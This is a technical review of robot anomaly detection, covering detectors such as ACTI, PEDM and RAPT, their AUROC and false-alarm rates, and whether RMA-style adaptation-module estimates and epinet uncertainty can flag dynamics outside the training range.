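Mittag and colleagues used matched-time evaluation to test their own detector, *ACTI*, against fourteen others. The six tasks were the lunar lander, the two-link pendulum, three simulated running or walking bodies and a simple video game. They trained ten policies per task and treated each policy as one observation in their statistics, because runs of the same policy resemble each other.

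ACTI uses two networks. A forward network predicts the change in state from the current state and command. A reverse network starts from the next state and the same command and predicts the step back. The detector subtracts one log-likelihood from the other, measures how far the result lies from its normal value at that time step, and averages that distance over 20 steps. The subtraction was meant to cancel the difficulty of transitions that are hard to predict in both directions.

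ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. PEDM was the best of the previously published detectors, at 0.917. Each network in PEDM predicts several possible next states, and the score is the error of the most accurate one, so a transition looks abnormal only if every prediction is inaccurate. On the simulated humanoid, PEDM was almost as good as ACTI (0.981 against 0.988). Averaged over all tasks, it was clearly worse at the weakest of five disturbance levels (0.827 against 0.923).

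PEDM also takes about 0.22 milliseconds to score a transition, compared with 0.0017 for ACTI. Both are fast enough for a robot that issues a command every 20 milliseconds.

The reverse network did not improve detection. A version of ACTI with only the forward network, and the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC not significantly different from the full version's and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version over their original design.

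Most of the improvement seems to come from how they process the residual. A baseline that uses the error of a single forward network, without these refinements, scored 0.911. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 at the middle disturbance level, and calibrating each time step separately added another 0.009. Averaging is easy to transfer to a real robot, but per-step calibration is not, because it needs runs that all start alike and develop in the same way, which a robot on an open-ended patrol does not have. Calibrating by the phase of its stride might work instead, but they did not test this.

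Giving detectors the command as well as the states raised AUROC by only 0.010, although the alarm came about six steps sooner. In a pilot with a single policy and the usual before-and-after comparison, the apparent gain was 0.09.

This is largely because the policies in these tests were nearly deterministic, so the state already determined most of the command. On a robot with an adaptation module, the command also depends on the module's estimate, so the same posture can lead to different commands. An operator's steering has the same effect. The command is probably more useful on such a robot than these simulations suggest.

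### How much of the 0.958 concerns dynamics?

The average of 0.958 covers four disturbances. Only one, a stuck actuator, changed how the simulated body moved. Mittag and colleagues created the other three by editing the recorded observations after the run had finished. They added noise, set readings to zero, or introduced a sudden shift in all readings.

They report tests with altered dynamics separately. In one, they multiply every change in state by a constant factor of up to 2.5, as a crude stand-in for altered mass, friction or motor strength. In another, the factor rises gradually. A third weakens the body's response only when the policy issues certain commands. The table gives the AUROC for some of these tests.

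| Task and change | ACTI | PEDM | Single forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum, sudden scaling | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Lunar lander, sudden scaling | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Lunar lander, gradual scaling | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Two-link pendulum, weaker response to one command | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Apart from sudden scaling on the pendulum, these scores are far below 0.958, and ACTI's lead over PEDM almost disappears. The low score for the weaker response makes sense because the dynamics are normal whenever the policy issues any other command.

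These tests excluded all three running and walking bodies because strong scaling made their simulations numerically unstable, and the weaker-response test failed other checks that Mittag and colleagues had set before running any detector. For legged machines, their only evidence about a disturbance that affects the motion itself therefore comes from the stuck actuator.

PEDM's AUROC on the lunar lander varied widely with the disturbance. It was 0.89 on the four main disturbances and 0.79 on sudden scaling, but 0.63 in the experiments of Prashant and colleagues, who drew new physical parameters at random. Their policies and evaluation also differed, so the disturbance is not the only possible cause. Still, an AUROC from one study is a poor guide to how the same detector will do on a different change.

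The false-alarm rates are also high. With the threshold low enough to detect 95% of abnormal steps, ACTI raised an alarm on 12.8% of normal steps and PEDM on 22%. These rates are averages over the four main disturbances, including the sensor faults, which are easy to detect.

### A quadruped on a rope, on rocks and under a pole

Marco and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process monitor on a real Unitree Go1, a smaller quadruped from the maker of the Go2. The robot walked around a circle 3 metres in diameter. They trained the monitor on ten minutes of undisturbed walking on flat ground. In later trials, an anchored rope pulled the robot off its path for part of the circle, rocks covered a section of the floor, or someone gently prodded the robot's body with a pole.

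The monitor works on a much coarser scale than a joint-level residual. Its state is the robot's position in the room and its heading, and its commands are the desired forward speed and turning rate. Ten times a second, it simulates 20 possible paths over the next three seconds and compares them with the robot's actual path. The table compares the share of time steps it flagged with the share flagged by a Gaussian process that had the same data but a standard, uninformed prior.

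| Condition | Informed model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocks | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Poking | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The standard model is useless as an alarm because it predicts even normal walking badly. With the same score and amount of data, the choice of predictor determined whether the monitor worked.

The informed model's percentages can't be read as detection rates, because even a perfect monitor would not have flagged every step. The rope was slack on part of the circle, and the rocks covered only a section. In Marco and colleagues' plot of the scores along the path, the high values lie where the rope was tight, which supports the claim that the monitor responds to the pull. But the percentages alone don't show whether an alarm was correct, came too early or lasted too long.

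The 1.8% is also a favourable figure, since it comes from the condition in which the model was trained. Marco and colleagues also waited until the experiment was over, then rescaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1 across all four conditions before applying the threshold. A robot in operation can't do this, because the scores from later disturbances aren't available yet. At ten steps a second, even 1.8% means about eleven flagged steps a minute.

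The position data came from a motion-capture system in the room, which a robot outdoors would not have. A monitor that uses only the robot's path could also miss a payload if the walking controller keeps the robot from slowing down or drifting sideways.

### A humanoid at 0.5% false alarms

The strictest test comes from Munn and colleagues, who fixed the false-alarm rate at a low value and measured how much their monitor, RAPT, still detected. They recorded normal motion of a simulated 29-joint G1 in four tasks: walking at a commanded speed, two dances, and throwing. At every time step, RAPT reads about 140 values and uses a recurrent network to output an expected value and a variance for each.

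The network predicts the next readings only in the walking task. In the other three tasks, it receives the current readings and has to reproduce them. Munn and colleagues discourage simple copying by adding noise to the input during training and passing the signal through a narrower layer. The network learns which combinations of joint angles, speeds and body tilt normally occur, and reproduces unusual ones badly.

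A reconstruction error rises when the robot moves strangely, whatever the command was, whereas a prediction residual rises when the motion doesn't fit the command. If a weakened motor still produces an ordinary-looking dance, the reconstruction error might stay low while a forward model's prediction error could rise. On average, though, the choice made little difference. In an ablation study of 48 models with different design choices, Munn and colleagues found that forward models detected 49.1% of abnormal runs and reconstruction models 48.6%, both at 0.5% false alarms. Forward prediction was better for walking, and reconstruction was better for the other tasks.

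RAPT can raise an alarm based on each reading's individual score, the average score over all readings, or whether any reading has left its normal range. The range check doesn't use a network. The main test used 4,096 simulated robots per task. Half of them moved normally, and the other half had one of 15 kinds of problem, including sensor faults, altered physics and communication errors. The table gives the share of abnormal runs that each monitor detected when 0.5% of normal runs raised an alarm.

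| Monitor | Throwing | Walking | First dance | Second dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 72% | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| LSTM-VAE (recurrent autoencoder) | 30% | 36% | 44% | 42% |
| Deep SVDD (distance from a learned centre) | 29% | 31% | 41% | 37% |
| Isolation forest (random splits of the readings) | 24% | 34% | 42% | 38% |
| PatchAD (general time-series network) | 14% | 16% | 17% | 16% |

RAPT does far better than its four competitors in every task. However, none of the four predicts the next state from the current state and command, so the table doesn't show how RAPT compares with PEDM or with the forward-only version of ACTI.

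In the ablation, the most important choice was how to combine the scores of the individual readings. Taking the highest score detected 54% of abnormal runs on average, while taking the mean detected 40%. This agrees with the earlier twelve-joint calculation, in which averaging in eleven healthy joints diluted the signal from one faulty joint. In that calculation, however, the mean did better when a weak effect was spread over the whole body. The 15 kinds of trouble include sensor faults that affect only a few readings, so the highest score may have a smaller advantage for a payload or a soft floor.

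Learned variances and recurrent memory also helped. Models that predicted a variance for each reading detected 53% of abnormal runs, compared with 43% for models that did not. Models with recurrent memory detected 52%, compared with 44% for those without it.

### Calibrating in simulation or on the robot

Even a healthy G1 gets higher scores than the simulated one because its friction, sensor noise and command delay are different. The designer has to decide whether to treat these higher scores as abnormal.

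Suppose the score for one knee never exceeds 4 in simulation and has a standard deviation of 1. RAPT sets the limit for a single reading at the highest normal score plus five standard deviations, which is 9 here. On the real robot, the same knee's score regularly reaches 12 because of friction that the simulator lacks, so the alarm sounds constantly. These alarms are correct because the knee differs from the training conditions, but they are too frequent to be useful to an operator.

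The alternative is to record a short normal run on the real robot and set the limits from that. If the spread stays the same, the knee's limit rises to 17 and the alarm stops. Munn and colleagues calibrate this way for deployment. However, anything already wrong with the robot during the calibration run then counts as normal. A worn gearbox, a badly tuned joint or a forgotten payload raises the limit, and a further change triggers the alarm only if it pushes the residual above the new limit.

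The choice depends on the purpose of the alarm. Limits from simulation can show whether the robot is outside its training range, while limits from a real run detect changes since that run. An engineer can use both, starting with the limits from simulation. Munn and colleagues report that, during setup, RAPT revealed badly tuned controller gains in the wrist joints, which the plain range check had missed. Once the engineer has fixed such errors, limits from a calibration run can keep the remaining mismatch from triggering the alarm.

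Calibrating on the robot doesn't give a known false-alarm rate. A limit of "highest score plus five standard deviations" is a rule of thumb, and its false-alarm rate depends on how long the calibration run was and whether it included turns, stops and uneven ground. The 0.5% false-alarm rate in the simulated comparison came from thousands of normal runs, which nobody has for a real humanoid.

### What 27 hardware runs can establish

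In one trial on the real G1, RAPT with its range check detected 18 of 24 abnormal runs and raised no alarm in three normal ones. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 53% to 90%.

The interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0% to about 71%, so three normal runs establish almost nothing about it. A monitor that raised a false alarm in 30% of normal runs would still have about a one-in-three chance of raising none in three runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, Munn and colleagues would need about 600 normal runs in a row without a false alarm.

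The false-alarm rate per run also depends on the run's length. A ten-minute run at 50 time steps per second would contain 30,000 steps, and a false alarm on just one of them would be enough for the monitor to fail the run. A false-alarm rate per hardware run therefore can't be compared with a rate from short simulated episodes unless the durations are similar.

On the same recordings, RAPT's network alone detected 16 of the 24 abnormal runs, the range check alone detected 15, and the LSTM-VAE detected 12, all without false alarms. The range check, which uses only a list of the highest and lowest normal readings, therefore did about as well as the neural network on that robot. The two caught partly different runs, so together they detected 18.

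The disturbances in that trial included payloads, soft ground and different footwear, but also pushes and obstacles. A push is brief and doesn't change the robot's dynamics. Detection rates that combine both kinds of disturbance are useful for deciding when to stop a robot, but they don't separately measure how well it recognises a lasting change in dynamics.

### False-alarm rates that a working robot could tolerate

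The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what the robot does after an alarm. RAPT can make the G1 stop, step backwards, or go limp in a controlled fall. If each alarm triggered a fall, even one false alarm per eight-hour shift would be a nuisance. At 50 time steps a second, a shift has 1.44 million time steps, so the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in a million time steps.

Most of the results in this section are far from one false alarm per shift. Danesh and Fern's monitors raised alarms on roughly one normal step in ten. When Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds from clean runs, they chose a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, about 72,000 times too high. These alarms would come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate interruptions, but the robot would still rarely work undisturbed. The reported AUROC values are useful for ranking detectors but don't show how much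 any detector would still catch at one false alarm per shift.

RAPT's false-alarm rate in simulation is the closest to usable. If an episode lasts 20 seconds, false alarms in 0.5% of episodes mean about one every 67 minutes, or seven in an eight-hour shift. That might be acceptable if the robot only pauses and asks for help. At this rate, RAPT detected 72% of abnormal runs, averaged over all 15 kinds of trouble. The figure could well be lower for changed dynamics alone, since Danesh and Fern found physics changes much harder to detect than sensor faults, and Mittag and colleagues' results for scaled dynamics suggest the same.

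When a change in dynamics lasts, the monitor can average residuals over a longer period than these tests did. A robot that picks up a 9 kg load carries it for minutes, producing thousands of residuals, while the longest average that Mittag and colleagues tried covered 50 steps. Averaging over a minute would suppress most random false alarms and still leave time to react to a worn motor or a heavy payload, though not to a patch of ice. The remaining false alarms would come mainly from slow changes in normal operation, such as gearboxes warming up or a battery running down, which averaging does not remove.

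## How is an adaptation module's estimate checked against the training range?

An adaptation module already computes its estimate for the policy, so comparing that estimate with the training range takes very little extra computation. A residual alarm, by contrast, usually needs a dynamics model just for monitoring. How much the range comparison can detect depends largely on how the module learned to estimate.

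### How RMA trains its module

Kumar and colleagues train RMA in two phases, both in simulation. In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 true values: the payload's mass and position (three numbers), the strengths of the twelve motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. An *encoder*, a small network $\mu$, compresses this list $e_t$ into the eight-number vector $z_t$. The policy reads the vector together with the robot's state and its own previous command:

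$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together to maximize the reward. The reward doesn't specify what the eight numbers should mean, so the encoder keeps whatever information helps the policy walk. This phase takes 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer.

Nobody can read $e_t$ off a real robot. In the second phase, the adaptation module $\phi$ therefore learns to recover the vector from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second:

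$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2$$

The encoder's output serves as the correct answer. This phase takes 80 million steps, or three hours.

During this phase, Kumar and colleagues have the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates, which are random at first, and record the correct vector for comparison. The training histories therefore include clumsy gaits. If the robot walked with the correct vector, the module would train only on smooth walking and might fail at the first stumble. Including clumsy gaits should also reduce false alarms, because a stumble alone no longer falls outside the module's training data.

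On the A1, the policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module runs ten times a second. Each estimate uses the last half second of history, so successive histories overlap by 80%, and ten estimates a second contain only about two independent ones.

The module doesn't recover the vector perfectly. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. The encoder compressed 147 values into a vector of eight, which the module estimated from about two seconds of history. Its error stayed high, probably because the history doesn't contain everything in the vector. In simulation, the robot stayed upright for an average of 11.4 seconds with the estimates, compared with 14.2 seconds for a policy that received the true vector. Training the policy further on the estimates raised the average to 14.0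 seconds.

The adaptation module's estimated vectors and the encoder's true vectors have different distributions, even on a normal robot. To learn which estimates an alarm should treat as normal, a designer therefore has to collect the module's outputs, not the encoder's, during simulated runs.

### Estimates with names

RMA built on an earlier method from *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017), in which Yu, Tan and colleagues trained a "universal policy" that takes physical parameters as an input. A second network, called *online system identification*, predicts these parameters from the current state and the last three states and commands. Like RMA's adaptation module, this network is trained with squared error, but its targets are physical quantities such as a mass in kilograms or a friction coefficient.

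They tested the pair on four simulated machines, each with one or two unknown parameters. In one test, a one-legged hopper crossed a track whose friction dropped from 0.9 to 0.55 for ten metres. The friction estimate followed the change, even though friction had stayed constant within each training run.

Another test used a cart that swings up a pole, with parameters beyond the training range. Training covered poles of 0.2 to 0.8 m with up to 1 kg at the tip, and the test used poles of up to 1.4 m with up to 1.9 kg. The policy did much better with the network's estimates than with the true values.

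Yu and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to vary its estimate over time and so switch between behaviours the policy already knew. A simpler possible explanation is that the estimates stayed within the training range, so the policy received only familiar inputs. It had never received a pole length of 1.4 m in training, but an estimate of 0.8 m would have been familiar. In that case, a range check would have raised no alarm for a pole 75% over the limit. Yu and colleagues report the policy's performance in this test but not the estimates, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

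Explicit estimates are easier to check but have worked less well for control, both on the A1 and on a four-fingered robot hand that turns objects with its fingertips. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hand turned heavy objects, such as a baseball, by an average of 24 radians per trial with a latent estimate and 10 radians with an explicit one. A designer who chooses the better controller will therefore often have only a latent estimate to monitor.

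### How the estimate moves during a slip or under a load

Kumar and colleagues poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and plotted two of the eight latent components as the robot crossed. Both components changed when the feet began to slip, about two seconds into the run. The robot recovered its gait, but the components did not return to their old values while the floor remained slippery. In another run, two other components jumped when someone threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back, and they also stayed at their new values. An alarm needs a lasting shift like this, which the residual of an adaptive predictor may not provide.

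However, the plots show only that the estimate responds to changes, not that it signals departure from the training range. The 5 kg load was below the 6 kg training limit, and the oily sheet was quite possibly within the friction range. A good range check should have raised no alarm in either run. The A1 also carried 12 kg, twice the limit, but the published plot is for the 5 kg load. Each plot shows a single run and a different pair of components, so neither shows how often such shifts occur in normal walking.

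Qi and colleagues recorded the latent estimate on a real hand while switching between six objects, one every 30 seconds. One component was higher for larger-diameter objects, and another was higher for lighter ones. The diameter component also varied as a single irregular object rotated, because the fingers touched wider and narrower parts in turn, and this variation is noise for an alarm.

They also plotted the estimates for six objects in two dimensions with *t-SNE*, which keeps close neighbours close together. Objects of different sizes and weights mostly occupied separate regions. But distances between regions in a t-SNE plot have little meaning, so the plot doesn't show how far an unfamiliar object would lie from familiar ones.

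The hand was trained only on simulated cylinders weighing 10 to 250 g, but it also turned real fruit, a shuttlecock and porous toys. The lightest object weighed 5 g, half the training minimum. According to Qi and colleagues, this worked because objects that seem different in reality can look similar in the latent space. If a shuttlecock produces nearly the same vector as some cylinder, the policy can handle it with movements it learned in training, but a check on the vector can't detect that the object is new.

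### Limits for named parameters

For an explicit estimate, the check can use the training limits directly. If parameter $i$ had the range $[l_i, u_i]$ in training, the alarm rule is

$$\hat\xi_i < l_i - k\sigma_i \quad\text{or}\quad \hat\xi_i > u_i + k\sigma_i \quad\text{for any } i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and $k$ sets a safety margin.

The margin is necessary when there are many parameters. Suppose the true values of the Go2's 26 parameters are spread evenly over their ranges, and an unbiased estimator makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 5% of each range's width. With no margin, about 4% of the estimates fall outside their limits, and 65% of normal robots raise an alarm because at least one estimate is outside. A margin of three standard deviations reduces that share to 0.1%. For the added mass, this raises the upper threshold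 from 3 to 3.6 kg, which is a small loss of sensitivity.

### Distances for latent vectors

A latent vector has no physical limits to compare with, because the scale of its components is arbitrary. If the encoder doubled its first output and the policy halved the weight it gives to that input, the robot would move exactly as before. Two training runs that start from different random weights can also produce quite different vectors for the same robot. A single component may depend on payload, friction and motor strength together, so no single value of it corresponds to a 6 kg payload.

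A designer can still record which vectors occur in training and measure how far a new one lies from them. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the weighted square already familiar from residual alarms, here with the mean $m$ and covariance $S$ of the recorded vectors:

$$d^2 = (\hat z - m)^T S^{-1} (\hat z - m)$$

The weighting is especially useful for latent vectors, whose components have arbitrary scales. Doubling a component, or making any other invertible linear change to the vector, also changes $S$ so that $d$ stays the same. Euclidean distance depends on the scales.

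The Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate small errors in components that hardly vary. If a component has a standard deviation of 0.001 across the training range, a harmless estimation error of 0.01 adds 100 to $d^2$. *ReMaD* (2026), which applies the distance to the internal vectors of classifiers, addresses this by keeping only the directions in which the vectors vary most, enough to account for 95% of the total variance, or 99% in some cases. On a robot this could remove useful evidence, since an out-of-range change might be easy to notice in a direction that barely varied in training.

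Distance is also a less sensitive test than separate limits on each parameter. If all 26 of the Go2's parameters were known exactly, $d^2$ would average 26 across the training range and exceed about 40 for one robot in a thousand. With the other 25 parameters at typical values, the added mass would have to reach about 5.5 kg before $d^2$ passed 40, whereas a limit on the mass itself would detect 3.1 kg.

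The formula also assumes that the training vectors form one compact cloud. Suppose that, along one direction, training produced vectors near −3 and near +3 but none in between. A vector at 0 is unlike anything in training, yet along that direction it sits exactly at the mean and contributes nothing to $d^2$. A *nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this error by comparing the estimate with stored training vectors $z_j$:

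$$d_{nn} = \min_j \lVert \hat z - z_j\rVert$$

Storing 100,000 vectors of eight numbers takes about 3 megabytes, which fits even on a cheap robot. The designer should first rescale the vectors by their covariance, because this distance does depend on the scale of each component. For both distances, the designer can set the threshold from normal runs kept out of the reference set, as for a residual.

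### Latent directions that don't affect the policy

A large distance doesn't necessarily affect the robot's behavior. If the policy gives almost no weight to some combination of the eight numbers, the estimate can move far in that direction with almost no effect on the commands.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning adaptive manipulation of objects with revolute joint*, dealt with this in a robot that opens cabinet doors. Their encoder compresses 16 door parameters into eight numbers, and they divide these into "policy-aware" parts, which affect the command, and "policy-unaware" parts, which don't. Some parameters can't be recovered from the robot's motion, so trying to estimate them adds noise. After ordinary training, they adjust the module again so that it reproduces the correct command instead of the correct vector:

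$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - a^*\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the command that follows from the true vector and $a^*$ the one that follows from the estimate.

Their encoder's training would also suit an alarm, because it pushes the vectors' components towards independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. If this worked perfectly, the squared length of a vector would follow a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom and would exceed 26 only once in a thousand estimates. However, the later adjustment makes this reference less reliable. Since the new loss depends only on commands, the estimate can drift in directions that don't affect them, and a distance check could raise a false alarm. Anyone using this method would have to collect the reference vectors after the adjustment.

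Ignored parameters can also cause missed alarms. RMA's training doesn't reward the encoder for preserving differences that don't affect how the robot should walk. Once the floor has enough grip to keep the feet from sliding, extra friction probably makes little difference to the best gait. A floor with a friction coefficient of 6, beyond the training maximum of 4.5, might then produce the same vector as one with a coefficient of 3. That wouldn't harm the policy, but an alarm meant to detect unfamiliar dynamics would miss the change.

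### Why a plain range check can stay silent

An explicit estimate seems to avoid these problems, since a 9 kg load should simply give an estimate of 9 kg. A network trained by squared error tends not to do this. For a given history $h$, the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of the true masses that could have produced that history, weighted by their probability:

$$\hat m(h) = \mathbb{E}[m \mid h]$$

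A network that has learned its task perfectly outputs the *conditional mean* of the mass given the history, which is a weighted average of the training masses. If those masses all lay between −1 and 3 kg, their weighted average does too, so the network can never output 3.1 kg for any history that training could produce.

A small example makes the effect concrete. Let the added mass be uniform on [−1, 3] kg, and replace the half-second history by a single measurement $y$, equal to the true mass plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Given $y$, the probability of each mass follows a bell curve centred on $y$ and cut off at −1 and 3. Its mean is

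$$\hat m(y) = y + \frac{\varphi(-1-y) - \varphi(3-y)}{\Phi(3-y) - \Phi(-1-y)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

| Reading | Ideal estimate | Inside the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.00 kg | yes |
| 3 kg | 2.20 kg | yes |
| 6 kg | 2.72 kg | yes |
| 9 kg | 2.84 kg | yes |

In the simulator, a reading of 9 kg could only come from a mass of at most 3 kg plus noise of at least 6 kg, so the best estimate is a mass just under 3 kg. Increasing the reading from 3 to 9 kg adds only 0.64 kg to the estimate, and checking the estimate against the 3 kg limit never raises an alarm.

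The same argument applies to latent estimates. The average of several training vectors lies in their *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, so no component can exceed its highest training value. A nearest-neighbour check can still raise an alarm if the average falls into a gap between groups of training vectors, but not if it is close to the training vectors for heavy loads.

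### What the network does beyond its data

The argument about averages describes an ideal estimator, which a real network approximates only where it has training data. In the example, 80 million training readings would include about 7,600 above 6 kg, roughly one above 8 kg, and almost certainly none above 9 kg. The network's output for a 9 kg reading is therefore extrapolation, and it depends on the network's design and training history. Extrapolation can take an estimate outside the training range, but research on neural networks gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it.

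*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Outside the training data, the output of such a network soon follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. A sloped line eventually crosses any limit, but in the mass example the ideal curve is nearly flat where the data end. A network that followed this curve up to a reading of 7 kg and then continued straight would not output 3 kg until the reading was about 12 kg.

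The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that intuitions about single units don't always carry over to other designs. A single *GELU*, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but the GELU network measured in that paper grew on both sides. Yu and colleagues used a network with tanh units to estimate parameters. The output of a tanh unit can't exceed 1 in magnitude, so the network's output must eventually level off, at a value unrelated to the training limits.

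*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a tendency that would be worse for an alarm. On eight image and text datasets, as the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For squared error, that prediction is the average of the training targets, which in the mass example is 1 kg, the exact middle of the range. The module could therefore estimate 1 kg for a robot under a 9 kg load.

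According to Kang and colleagues, unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed terms added in each layer dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. They didn't test robots, but an RMA history, like an image, contains many numbers, about 2,100 for half a second.

How the estimate moves may depend on the kind of change. A heavier load might exaggerate a pattern the module learned in training, such as legs sagging below their commanded angles, so the estimate could keep rising linearly. Foam might produce a pattern unlike any the module learned, so the estimate could drift back towards the average. Nobody seems to have measured this on an adaptation module. Until someone does, an estimate near the middle of the training range is weak evidence that the robot is within that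 range.

### Making the check more sensitive

In the mass example, a higher reading always gives a higher estimate, so the estimate can support an alarm, but a threshold of 3 kg is too high. If the threshold is lowered to 2.72 kg, the alarm sounds when the reading reaches 6 kg. A 9 kg load then triggers it on 99.9% of readings, while a 3 kg load, the heaviest in training, triggers it on about 0.1%.

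This suggests watching for *pile-up*, the tendency of estimates to collect just inside a limit $u$. The monitor counts the share of the last $n$ estimates that fall within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$P_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\hat m_i > u - \varepsilon]$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ = 0.28 kg and the alarm sounds when at least three of 100 independent estimates fall in this zone. A 3 kg load then triggers the alarm in 0.04% of 100-estimate windows, a 4 kg load in 40%, and a 5 kg load in practically all of them. RMA produces about two independent estimates a second, so each window lasts about 50 seconds, which is acceptable for detecting a payload but too slow for detecting a patch of ice.

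More precise measurements make pile-up harder to use. With a noise of 0.1 kg instead of 1 kg, a 3 kg load gives an estimate of about 2.92 kg, and a 9 kg load gives almost exactly 3 kg. A fitting error of a few hundredths of a kilogram in the network could hide that difference. The count also can't distinguish a 9 kg load from anything else that raises the mass estimate.

Another approach is to train the estimator on a wider range than the policy. If the estimator's training covers −1 to 15 kg, readings of 3, 6 and 9 kg give ideal estimates of 3.00, 6.00 and 9.00 kg, which the alarm compares with the policy's limit of 3 kg plus a margin. In the one-measurement example, this adds no information, because a threshold of 6.00 kg on the wide estimate and one of 2.72 kg on the narrow estimate both correspond to a reading of 6 kg. But the network has plenty of training data near the alarm threshold,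 and whether the alarm goes off no longer depends on small fitting errors.

The policy should still receive values from its own range, because the cart-pole result of Yu and colleagues suggests that true values beyond the range can make it perform badly. The designer might cap the estimate at 3 kg before passing it to the policy and send the full value only to the alarm. Training data may be difficult to collect, because the histories come from simulated walks with the policy, and a robot that collapses under 15 kg after one second provides little walking to learn from. The same compression also begins again at the limits of the wider range.

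A designer can also leave out the network and fit the parameters by least squares. For a recorded motion, the rigid-body equation is linear in quantities such as masses, so the torques can be written as $\tau = Y\theta$ plus noise, where $Y$ depends on the motion and $\theta$ lists the unknown parameters. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = (Y^TY)^{-1}Y^T\tau$$

This formula contains no training range. In the mass example it simply returns the reading, so 9 kg remains 9 kg.

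However, this method is more sensitive to poor excitation. For example, it estimates a joint's damping by dividing a torque by the joint's speed. A torque error of 0.1 newton-metres causes an error of 0.1 in the damping coefficient when the joint turns at 1 radian per second, but an error of 10 at 0.01 radians per second. A meaningless estimate could therefore trigger an alarm when the robot is nearly motionless. The matrix $(Y^TY)^{-1}$, multiplied by the noise variance, gives the expected error, and the margin $k\sigma_i$ should grow with it. On a walking robot, the equation also requires the forces at the feet, but the A1's foot sensors only register whether a foot is touching the ground.

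### The missing test of range checks as alarms

No published experiment seems to have used a range check on an adaptation module as an alarm and reported its detection and false-alarm rates. The studies of RMA, its two-legged version and the robot hand measure how well the robot performs, and their plots illustrate what the estimate responds to. The case for and against range checks therefore rests on these plots, the argument about conditional means, and studies of other kinds of network.

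The closest published test uses the latent space of a *world model*, a network trained to predict what the robot will observe next, rather than an adaptation module's estimate. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) measures distances in this space to sort an inspection robot's runs into successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. The Mahalanobis distance identified the unfamiliar runs with 100% accuracy at all three thresholds tested, but it was prone to overfitting to the calibration runs. Straight-line distance did worse, which the paper attributes partly to the fact that it ignores covariance.

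This result favours the Mahalanobis distance over the plain one, but it may not hold for adaptation modules. A world model has to represent whatever helps it predict the next observation, while a module like RMA's represents only what should change the robot's gait. Queeney and colleagues consider a standard module's estimate reliable only for histories like those in training, so GRAM monitors the module's uncertainty instead of the position of its estimate.

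In a fairly simple direct test, an experimenter could load a quadruped in steps from 0 to 12 kg, repeat each walk on several floors, and record the estimates. The thresholds would have to come from separate runs within the training range. The test would also show whether the estimate keeps rising past the training limit, clusters just below it, or drifts back to the middle of the range, and therefore which remedy is worth building.

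## Does the estimator's own uncertainty give a better warning?

An adaptation module's estimate can stay inside the training range after the robot has left it, so the value of the estimate is a weak warning. GRAM, the Go2 system of Queeney and colleagues, computes several estimates from the same third of a second of motion and measures how much they differ. It is trained to produce similar estimates for familiar motion, so a large difference suggests that the motion is unfamiliar.

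### Several estimates from one history

An engineer could get several estimates by training several modules, but each one adds computation. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that needs less computation, a single network with an additional random input. More training data would remove *epistemic* uncertainty but not *aleatoric* uncertainty. The paper's example is a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. If a classifier gives each animal 50%, the percentages alone don't show whether people disagree about the drawing or the classifier has seen too few drawings like it.

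GRAM adds a small network, the *epinet*, to an ordinary adaptation module:

$$\hat z^{(i)} = \phi_{\text{base}}(h) + \phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde h,\, w^{(i)})$$

Here $h$ is the history, $\tilde h$ is the history together with the activations of the base network's last hidden layer, and $w^{(i)}$ is a list of eight random numbers. The robot draws eight such lists and gets eight estimates, each with eight components. The spread is the sum of the components' variances:

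$$s^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \operatorname{Var}_i\big(\hat z^{(i)}_k\big)$$

The base network runs once per history, and only the epinet, which has two hidden layers of 16 units, runs eight times. Osband and colleagues found that, on a large image benchmark, a classifier with an epinet was better at jointly predicting several labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, and had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

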